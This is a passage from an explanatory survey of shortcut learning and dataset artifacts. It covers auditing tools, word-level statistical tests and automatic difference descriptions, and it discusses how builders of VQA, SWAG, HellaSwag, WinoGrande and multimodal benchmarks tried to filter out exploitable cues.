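| 5% and 5% | 0 | 0.007 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.028 | 0.104 or 0.210 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.048 | 0.166 or 0.258 |

The two figures in the last column depend on which hospital had the higher pneumonia rate. A developer could have calculated the utilities from a spreadsheet, and they rank the datasets correctly whichever hospital had the higher rate. They don't show the size of the loss, which was much larger when Mount Sinai had more of the cases. The utilities also look small because only 5% of the patients had pneumonia, so the total uncertainty about whether a patient had it was 0.286 bits.

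G-AUDIT has an optional step for estimating how much an attribute could harm a model's performance. The auditor adds an obvious artificial mark to the data, gives it the same utility as the real attribute, trains a diagnostic model, and tests it on pictures where the mark always points to the wrong label. For the year and image size in ISIC 2019, the estimated worst-case drop in AUROC was about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, since a real attribute may be harder to detect than the mark and may never point to the wrong label so consistently. The step also requires training the kind of model that the audit was supposed to precede.

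### Would an audit have caught the watermarks and chest drains?

Drenkow and colleagues write that researchers found the watermarks and chest drains in X-rays by manual inspection, and that G-AUDIT would have detected such cues automatically before training. But G-AUDIT could have detected them only if someone had recorded them as attributes.

Nobody could have audited ChestX-ray14 for drains until Oakden-Rayner looked through the pneumothorax images and noted which ones had a drain. Calculating the utility would also require knowing how often drains appear in the other images. A radiologist who has collected that information already suspects the shortcut, so the audit mainly measures how useful it is.

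The claim is stronger for the COVID-19 datasets because their builders knew which collection each X-ray came from. An audit that included the collection as an attribute would have assigned that attribute the highest possible utility.

The copyright tag in PASCAL would have had low utility even if someone had recorded it. Suppose that horses appear in 5% of the pictures, and that the tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures and nowhere else. Every tagged picture then shows a horse, but the tag's utility is only about 0.045 bits out of a possible 0.286, because the other 99% of the pictures have no tag and its absence is barely informative. An auditor who checked only the features with the highest utility might therefore miss a rare cue that is always right.

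### Testing one word at a time

In a text, every word can serve as an attribute without anyone recording it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned this into a statistical test. For each word, the test compares the share of its occurrences that have a given label with the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the expected share. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. If a word occurs 900 times and 45% of those occurrences are in contradictions, then z is 0.117/0.0157, or about 7.4.

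Testing every word in a vocabulary produces some large z values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the 28,000 words they tested. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The table applies the formula to four cases. The count for "nobody" comes from Poliak and colleagues, and the other counts are made up.

| Occurrences | Share with one label | z |
|---|---|---|
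| 900 | 45% | 7.4 |
| 90 | 45% | 2.3 |
| 125,000 | 34% | 5.0 |
| 52 ("nobody") | 100% | 10.2 |

Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used, would rank the first two rows equally, because in a balanced dataset it depends only on the share. It therefore needs an arbitrary rule for rare words. The z-test accounts for the number of occurrences, and it flagged many more words in SNLI. The words "for" and "to" had the highest values for "neutral", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a caption uncertain.

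In the third row, the test is so sensitive that it flags a very common word for a deviation of less than one percentage point, which would hardly help a classifier. The number of flagged words also depends on the size of the dataset. When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a random quarter of SNLI, far fewer words passed the threshold, although the workers' habits were the same.

They explain this with a simple model of a biased writer. In a task with two labels, the writer thinks of examples in which a word goes equally often with either label, but rejects some of those with label 0. If r is the probability of rejecting one, the share of the word's occurrences that have label 1 becomes

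p = 1 / (2 − r)

A writer who rejects one such example in five raises the share from 50% to 56%. Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the share at 56% and only makes the deviation easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether trained models respond to the flagged words by giving single-word inputs to a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

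### Is every correlation with a word spurious?

Besides proposing a test, Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They say even "amazing" shouldn't count as evidence that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They agree that using the word helps a system built to sort reviews, but they object to using the same data to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

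Eisenstein (2022) responds in *Informativeness and Invariance* with the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews, and the single-word test will flag both. But we can easily imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, and hardly any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

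He then builds a small artificial language in which reviews praise or criticize pizza or sushi. A number α controls how much the reviewers prefer pizza, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. With α at 0.5, three quarters of them are positive. Setting α to zero removes the correlation between pizza and praise without removing anything a model should learn.

Removing the correlation for the adjectives would require much stranger data. "Delicious" becomes uninformative only if it appears as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, which requires many sentences like "the pizza wasn't delicious". To make every part of the sentence uninformative, half of the positive reviews would have to be negations of something bad and half of the negative ones negations of something good, which isn't how people write. Even in such a dataset, changing "delicious" to "disappointing"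 would reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a word can determine the label without correlating with it.

Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be spurious in the causal sense, and that only knowledge of the task can show whether it is. This position is more useful for the problem of shortcuts, because a shortcut feature fails on data from elsewhere, and "pizza" is likely to fail there while "amazing" is not. Gardner and colleagues make an exception that supports him. In a second dataset, the task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this near-perfect correlation as an artifact, because it is a fact about English.

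Negation doesn't fully fit either view. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the label does depend on some features that models misuse. A model is using "not" as a shortcut if it treats the word as proof of a contradiction, but it would misunderstand the sentence if it ignored the word.

The test can also miss shortcuts made of several features. In the pictures of stars and moons, neither coordinate alone correlates with the label, but the two together determine it. The single-word test would similarly miss the overlap between a premise and its hypothesis, because overlap isn't a property of any one word.

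### Asking a language model what differs

A language model can propose cues that nobody has put on a list. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that takes two sets of texts and describes how they differ:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use it to find texts that are especially typical of each.
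2. Give GPT-3, a large language model, five texts from each set and ask it to complete a sentence about how they differ. Repeat this with other texts to collect 60 proposals.
3. Have a second model judge each proposal on 400 random pairs, with one text from each set.
4. Report the five proposals that distinguish the sets best.

They evaluated it on 54 classification tasks for which people had already written descriptions. In 76% of the tasks, at least one of the five proposals had the same meaning as a human description, or a similar meaning. That result came from a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on similar problems. A smaller version, without this training or the second model to check its proposals, did so in 7% of the tasks.

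The system also found shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues gave it the contradicting and the entailed hypotheses from MultiNLI, without the premises, it proposed that the contradictions contain negative statements. Researchers had known this since 2018. Leaving out the premises was also a large part of the discovery, because the hypotheses alone shouldn't reveal the label, so any difference between the two sets was suspicious.

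A more informative result came from a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not spam, for which the system proposed that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took a classifier that was 99% accurate on the collection and tested it on ten of their own messages about research, each with a link. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. Ten messages are few, but removing the links directly tested a cue that came from a description of the data.

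In another case, the system identified where a dataset's sentences came from, which later researchers had overlooked. Several papers had used the dataset, called SUBJ, to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which matches the description in the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset.

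A later version lets the user state what the comparison is for (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*). In one of its tests, the user asks how the texts differ in topic. The texts differ more obviously in language, but an answer that mentions the language counts as wrong. This suits someone studying topics, but someone looking for shortcuts often needs to see the differences that nobody thought to ask about.

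### Describing differences between pictures

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, did the same for pictures with a system called VisDiff. One model captions 20 random pictures from each set, GPT-4 proposes differences between the two lists of captions, and the system repeats this with other samples. CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, then scores how well each proposal fits every picture, and the system ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the sets.

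The benchmark contains 187 pairs of picture sets, each pair with a known difference. In the hardest group, one set might show people practising yoga in the mountains while the other shows people meditating there. For this group, the top proposal was right in 61% of cases, and at least one of the top five was right in 80%. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gave the model that proposes differences more detailed descriptions of each set. This improved every score on the 150 pairs it used except one, which was already 99%.

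These scores don't measure how well the systems would find a shortcut. The benchmark's differences are in the main subject or the style of the pictures, which captions usually mention. Captions are less likely to mention a copyright tag in a corner, and if none do, GPT-4 can't propose it. Even if some did, comparing horse pictures with other pictures would put "contains a horse" at the top of the list. The tag could only appear further down, among other true differences, and a person would have to recognize it as a problem.

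A small sample can also miss a shortcut. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, a random sample of five will miss it about a third of the time. The text system shows GPT-3 only five texts from each set, though choosing typical ones with a classifier should make a miss less likely.

*UNMASK* starts from training texts without their labels. A language model reads them in small batches and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It must write each pattern as a rule that a computer can check exactly, so counting how often the pattern appears with each label takes no judgement. This addresses a weakness that Zhong and colleagues reported in their own system, whose second model couldn't reliably tell whether a message contained a link.

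### Can anyone predict the problem from samples?

Neither the text system's 54 tasks nor VisDiff's benchmark measures how often people or AI systems can look at samples before training and name a shortcut they haven't been told about. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability. Fine-tuning a language model on texts that appear unrelated to pandas, for example, can make it more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. This is an unintended effect of a pattern in the data, though not a shortcut to a label.

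They built four datasets of this kind and tried to predict the effects by searching for keywords and by having GPT-4o judge the texts. Both methods scored zero on all four. Success was almost impossible because people and language models had already screened the datasets to remove anything that seemed related to the target. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about ordinary data, in which nobody has hidden the cue. Wang and colleagues also state that human annotators can't reliably identify such risks.

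Their own method uses the model before fine-tuning. It runs the training texts through the model, averages the internal activations, and adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers questions about its favourites. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
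| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method predicted the right direction for three targets but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the actual result was a steep fall. Fine-tuning on ordinary texts caused an even larger fall, to 0.8%, so the hidden pattern doesn't explain the drop. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, a developer couldn't make that choice before training.

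The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning and testing. Training a model of this size also took little computing time.

### Cues that people can't see

People can't find an invisible cue by looking at samples. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some of their skin pictures and reduced its strength until people could no longer perceive it. At a strength of 0.05 on their scale, a network still identified the noisy pictures perfectly. At 0.01 its AUROC was 0.71, and at 0.001 it did no better than chance.

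Image height in ISIC 2019 is a naturally occurring example. The probe could predict a picture's original height even after the software had cropped and resized every picture to the same dimensions. The resizing may leave traces, or the height may correlate with a camera whose pictures differ in some other way. Networks can similarly recover race from X-rays. A system such as VisDiff doesn't help with these features because it relies on captions, and the captioning model can't describe them.

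A probe can find such cues only if someone supplies the attribute to predict. The easiest attribute to supply is the source, since the people who combine two collections know which collection each item came from. Torralba and Efros used a probe of this kind, a classifier that predicted which dataset a picture came from.

### Detectable but not exploited

A cue can be present in the data without affecting the model. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such a case in GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. Each question hides part of a passage from a real document. The right option is always the original text, and the wrong ones are always plausible replacements written by a language model, which creates the same risk as in HellaSwag.

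Xin first tested whether a classifier could tell original from machine-made text using surface statistics. The classifier received five statistics about each option, such as the share of rare words and how much the word lengths vary. On 315,499 options its AUROC was 0.562, where guessing gives 0.5. It was slightly higher for mathematics (0.584) and science (0.583), and only 0.416 for computer code.

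In all ten code questions that Xin checked by hand, each wrong option was the right code with one small change, such as "<" replaced by ">". Xin attributes the low score of 0.416 to this similarity. But nearly identical options should give a score of about 0.5, and with more than 100,000 options, chance can't explain the difference. If the random split separated options from the same question, a right answer in the test set would often have had only wrong near-copies in the training set. A classifier that memorized those would mistake the right answer for a machine-made one. The results fit this explanation, because the classifier that scored 0.416 combines many decision trees and can memorize its training data, while a logistic regression, which can barely memorize, scored 0.503.

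Xin then trained one small language model on the original questions and another on a version in which a language model had reworded all the options, right and wrong alike. For code, the rewording changed only names, comments and layout. Both models took the same three tests. The first left the questions unchanged. In the neutral test every option was reworded, and in the adversarial test one wrong option kept its original wording. A model that had learned to recognize machine-made text should react to that option differently, and Xin measured the reaction as

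gap = accuracy on the neutral test − accuracy on the adversarial test

| Trained on | Unchanged (%) | Neutral (%) | Adversarial (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 28.3 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Reworded questions | 29.9 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 2.7 |

The model trained on the original questions didn't have the larger gap, so Xin concludes that it had not exploited the cue. This is weak evidence, because there is little sign that either model had learned much, whether reasoning or a shortcut. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, and both models scored only a few points above that on the unchanged questions and below it on the two tests used for the gap. Xin also trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and acknowledges that longer training might change the result. With 900 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost three points, far more than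 the difference between the gaps.

The adversarial test also has a problem, because the wrong option that kept its wording is machine-made, and a model that had learned to avoid machine-made text should avoid it. Xin instead expects the option to attract the model because its wording looks authentic. A model that used the cue as it had learned to in training might therefore have a smaller gap, or a negative one.

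The tag on horse images in PASCAL is better evidence that a network can be trained on data with a useful cue without relying on it. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, while the neural network's output hardly changed without it. An audit of the data would have given the developers of both models the same warning.

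## Did dataset builders who expected shortcuts manage to prevent them?

Several research groups expected models to take shortcuts and tried to remove the cues before releasing their datasets. Other researchers then trained stronger models on the same data, which showed how much the builders had missed.

### Guessing answers about photographs

VQA, a 2015 dataset for visual question answering, has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs. A model is supposed to answer by examining the photograph, but it can guess many answers from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%. People wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they rarely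 asked about things that weren't in it.

Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers question by question, because making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would still have let a model guess many answers from the opening words. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those that begin "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already balanced individual yes/no questions about clipart scenes, pairing nearly every question with one scene where the answer is yes and a closely related one where it is no.

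Photographs are harder to edit than clipart, so Goyal and colleagues instead showed online workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers chose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The enlarged dataset is called VQA v2.

The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, partly because some answers, such as the colour of a banana, hardly ever vary. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

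A model given only the question scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the original dataset, and 43.0% when trained and tested on VQA v2. Such a model can't get both photographs in a pair right, but it can still get one right. If white is still the most common colour, "white" is still the best guess. Models that also received the photograph changed less than Goyal and colleagues had hoped when trained on the pairs. One such model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs when trained on the original data and in 49.4% when trained on VQA v2.

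### Changing the answers between training and testing

The training and test sets of VQA v2 still have similar answers to each type of question, so guessing the common ones still improves a model's score. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by dividing the same questions differently. They grouped the questions by opening words and answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the version made from the first VQA dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. The table compares VQA v2 with its rearranged version, VQA-CP v2. MCB is the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge.

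| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for each question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 |

MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model had learned which answer usually follows a question's opening words, and it kept giving that answer when the photograph contradicted it.

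This is a harsh test, because the training set contains almost no examples of the combinations in the test set. It also undoes part of the balancing, because the two photographs in a pair have different answers and the new division often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. The drop therefore shows that these models use strong answer patterns when the training data contain them, but it doesn't show that the pairs in VQA v2 failed. The 43.0% score from questions alone is more direct evidence that guessing still raises scores on VQA v2.

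### Filtering out endings that a classifier can spot

The builders of SWAG, a test of common sense, started with a different worry. Each of its 113,000 items gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings, and a model has to choose what happens next. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, knew from the hypothesis-only results of that year that people leave annotation artifacts when they write wrong answers. They used real captions as the right endings and had a language model write the wrong ones. Machine-written text has patterns of its own, so they removed the most recognizable endings with a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

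1. Generate 1,023 wrong endings for each context and provisionally select nine.
2. Divide the contexts at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). Train a classifier on the large part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the small part, find the selected endings that the classifier rates as less likely to be real than the true ending. For each context, replace two of these with unused endings that it rates higher.
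4. Repeat with a new random division until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

People then checked the surviving endings, and the researchers discarded any that were gibberish or that a worker preferred to all the others.

The classifier combined four simple models that used sentence length, word predictability, the words present, and short word patterns. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. FastText, which had done well when given only SNLI's hypotheses, scored only 29.0% on SWAG, where chance is 25%. The best model of the time scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%.

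But in the same paper, a network that used ELMo, a set of word representations from a pretrained language model, scored about 43% from the endings alone. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because their filters checked only the style of the second sentence.

### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT appeared later the same year and scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on altered versions of the dataset.

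| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending shuffled | 60.4 |

BERT could therefore answer most items without knowing what had happened before. Some of this ability may come from legitimate knowledge, since an ending like "rides a horse using a hose" is implausible in any context, and even its shuffled words look odd together. But after training on SWAG, BERT scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, the dataset that Zellers and colleagues built in response, and a model that had relied mainly on common sense should have done better.

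They also tested whether a stronger filter would have prevented the shortcuts in SWAG. They repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, using wrong endings from SWAG's original language model. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, so a stronger filter would not have been enough for these endings. When a newer language model, GPT, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

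HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. Many of its 70,000 items come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and have two-sentence endings. Longer endings give GPT more chances to make a mistake that people notice but BERT misses. On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The filtering was also effective against weaker models. The best of the original SWAG models fell from 59% on SWAG to 33% on HellaSwag.

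### Does filtering against one model stop the next?

Zellers and colleagues tried to forecast how a stronger model would perform on filtered data by filtering the WikiHow items with a smaller version of BERT and testing the large version, which has about three times as many parameters. The large version scored 63%, compared with about 41% when it had also done the filtering. Because the same model was tested both times, the extra 22 points came from the wrong endings that the smaller filter had left in. This is direct evidence that filtering against one model leaves shortcuts that a stronger model can use.

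They noted that 63% was still far from solving the task. Extrapolating from earlier models, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. Algorithms did improve, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports a score of 93% for a model published in 2021.

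A score of 93% could come from better common sense or from leftover cues. But the endings still contained usable information. Balepur and colleagues found that Llama-2 chose the right ending more than half the time without seeing the context.

### Removing whole items from a set of pronoun puzzles

WinoGrande, from 2020, is a collection of pronoun puzzles. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a statue doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model must decide whether "it" means the statue or the suitcase. WinoGrande's builders expected word associations to reveal the answers to some puzzles, so they used an algorithm called AFLite to remove those puzzles.

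AFLite drops whole items, whereas SWAG's filtering replaces wrong endings. AFLite trains classifiers on parts of the dataset, applies them to items they weren't trained on, and removes the items they predict most reliably. It then repeats the process on the remaining items, because removing some can change which others are predictable. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, add that AFLite's developers compared the filtered data with random subsets of the same size. They needed this comparison to separate the effect of removing predictable items from the effect of having less data.

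The developers designed AFLite to "systematically discover and filter any dataset artifact" in commonsense problems that online workers had written. The first models tested on WinoGrande scored 79%, and a larger one published the same year scored 90%. It is unclear from this rise alone whether the larger model understood the puzzles better or used cues that AFLite had missed. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite a 2021 study of such puzzles by Elazar and colleagues as part of the evidence that high scores often come from spurious correlations.

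### Questions that don't need the image

As with VQA, models can answer some questions in newer image-and-text benchmarks without seeing the images, and today's language models also know far more than earlier ones did. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, without the images.

The builders of MMStar, a 2024 benchmark, expected that some questions could be answered without the image. They excluded questions that language models answered correctly without it, then chose the final set by hand. The filter still worked when Brown and colleagues later tested Qwen2-7B, a language model, without the images. It scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

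A filter that removes questions a model can already answer can't reveal patterns that a model would learn from more questions of the same kind. For example, in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of rooms in videos, "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, which tests how well models judge images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

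Brown and colleagues propose that designers look for such patterns by training a probe model on the test set itself:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images.
3. Score it on the fifth part, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it.
4. Subtract the same language model's score before this training.

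The last step separates what the model learned from the benchmark from what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, the model did equally badly on MMStar and VSI-Bench, so they would have looked about equally safe from shortcuts on the usual test without images. Training on other questions from the same benchmark helped far more on VSI-Bench, whose builders had generated most of the questions from templates. This training hardly helped on MMMU, which suggests that GPT-4o had relied on general knowledge.

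The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, so designers could easily run it before release. Like other partial-input baselines, it can't detect cues that involve the part of the input it leaves out, which here is the image.

### Pruning the exposed questions

Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, using hand-written rules for each type of question. For example, they removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. They tested a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions on the pruned version.

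| | With the video (%) | Without it (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Pruned version | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automatic procedure modelled on AFLite widened the difference less than hand-pruning did, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The hand-pruned version had little or only a modest effect on five of the seven models tested.

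The lower score without the video is good evidence that the old cues had helped this model, but weaker evidence that the pruned questions are free of cues. The model's training questions still had the old patterns, so it kept giving typical answers after the researchers had removed many of the questions those answers fit. A model trained on questions like the remaining ones might learn different patterns. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns and that they didn't run their probe on the pruned version.

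The choice of probe also matters. A second probe, a random forest that uses hand-crafted features of each question, selected largely different questions for removal than the language model did. A designer who pruned with only one of them would keep many questions that the other had flagged.

### The case against balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that builders can't win this race. Each dataset falls to a larger model within a year or two, builders filter the next one more aggressively, and the cycle starts again. Gardner and colleagues had proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky answer that balancing single words is not enough, and illustrate it with four training examples for judging opinions:

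| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

In a sentiment dataset where every word appears once with each label, no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good".

Balancing pairs of words would leave cues made of three words, and so on for longer combinations. If builders balanced combinations of every length, they would have to balance whole texts. Each text would then appear equally often with every label, and a model could learn nothing from the data.

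This proves that total balance is useless, but partial balance could still be useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balance would remove all spurious correlations and still leave something to learn. On HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%, which shows that builders can remove much of what one model uses without removing what people use.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that builders shouldn't want complete balance. When people lack context, they rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy or that Joe Biden was the US president in 2022. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data that contradict them half the time would lose useful knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that models shouldn't use social stereotypes as defaults. For other cases, they recommend training examples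 with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and models that can decline to answer when they are unsure.

### What removing the strongest cues still achieves

The worry about lost knowledge applies mainly to training data. Leaving easily guessed questions out of a test doesn't change what a model has learned, and it can make the test more informative.

Goyal and colleagues tested two trained models on yes/no questions from the original VQA dataset and from the balanced version, VQA v2. On the original questions, MCB scored 81.2% and HieCoAtt 80.0%. On the balanced questions, the same trained models scored 70.4% and 67.6%, so the gap grew from 1.2 points to 2.8 although only the test had changed. When the models were also trained on the balanced data, the gap was 5.6 points. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the expectation that guessable questions hide differences between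 models by giving all of them easy points.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalize. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) found some support for this in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They trained a model on MultiNLI, giving less weight to examples whose labels a classifier could predict from the hypothesis alone. With one setting, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 76.2% to 71.5%, but accuracy on JOCI, which was collected differently, rose from 41.2% to 48.8%. Every other setting they tried also improved accuracy on JOCI.

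Removing only the cues on a list achieves less. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI's hypotheses for words and phrases that usually go with one label. They deleted 56% of the training examples for containing such a phrase, then trained the InferSent model on the rest. They tested it on easy items, where the phrases point to the right label, and hard items, where they point to a wrong one.

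| Training data | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Without examples containing listed phrases | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| The same number of examples deleted at random | 96.9 | 56.0 |

The gap between easy and hard items shrank from 38 points to 25, but mostly because the model did worse on the easy ones. Accuracy on the hard items was 5.5 points higher after removing the listed phrases than after random deletion.
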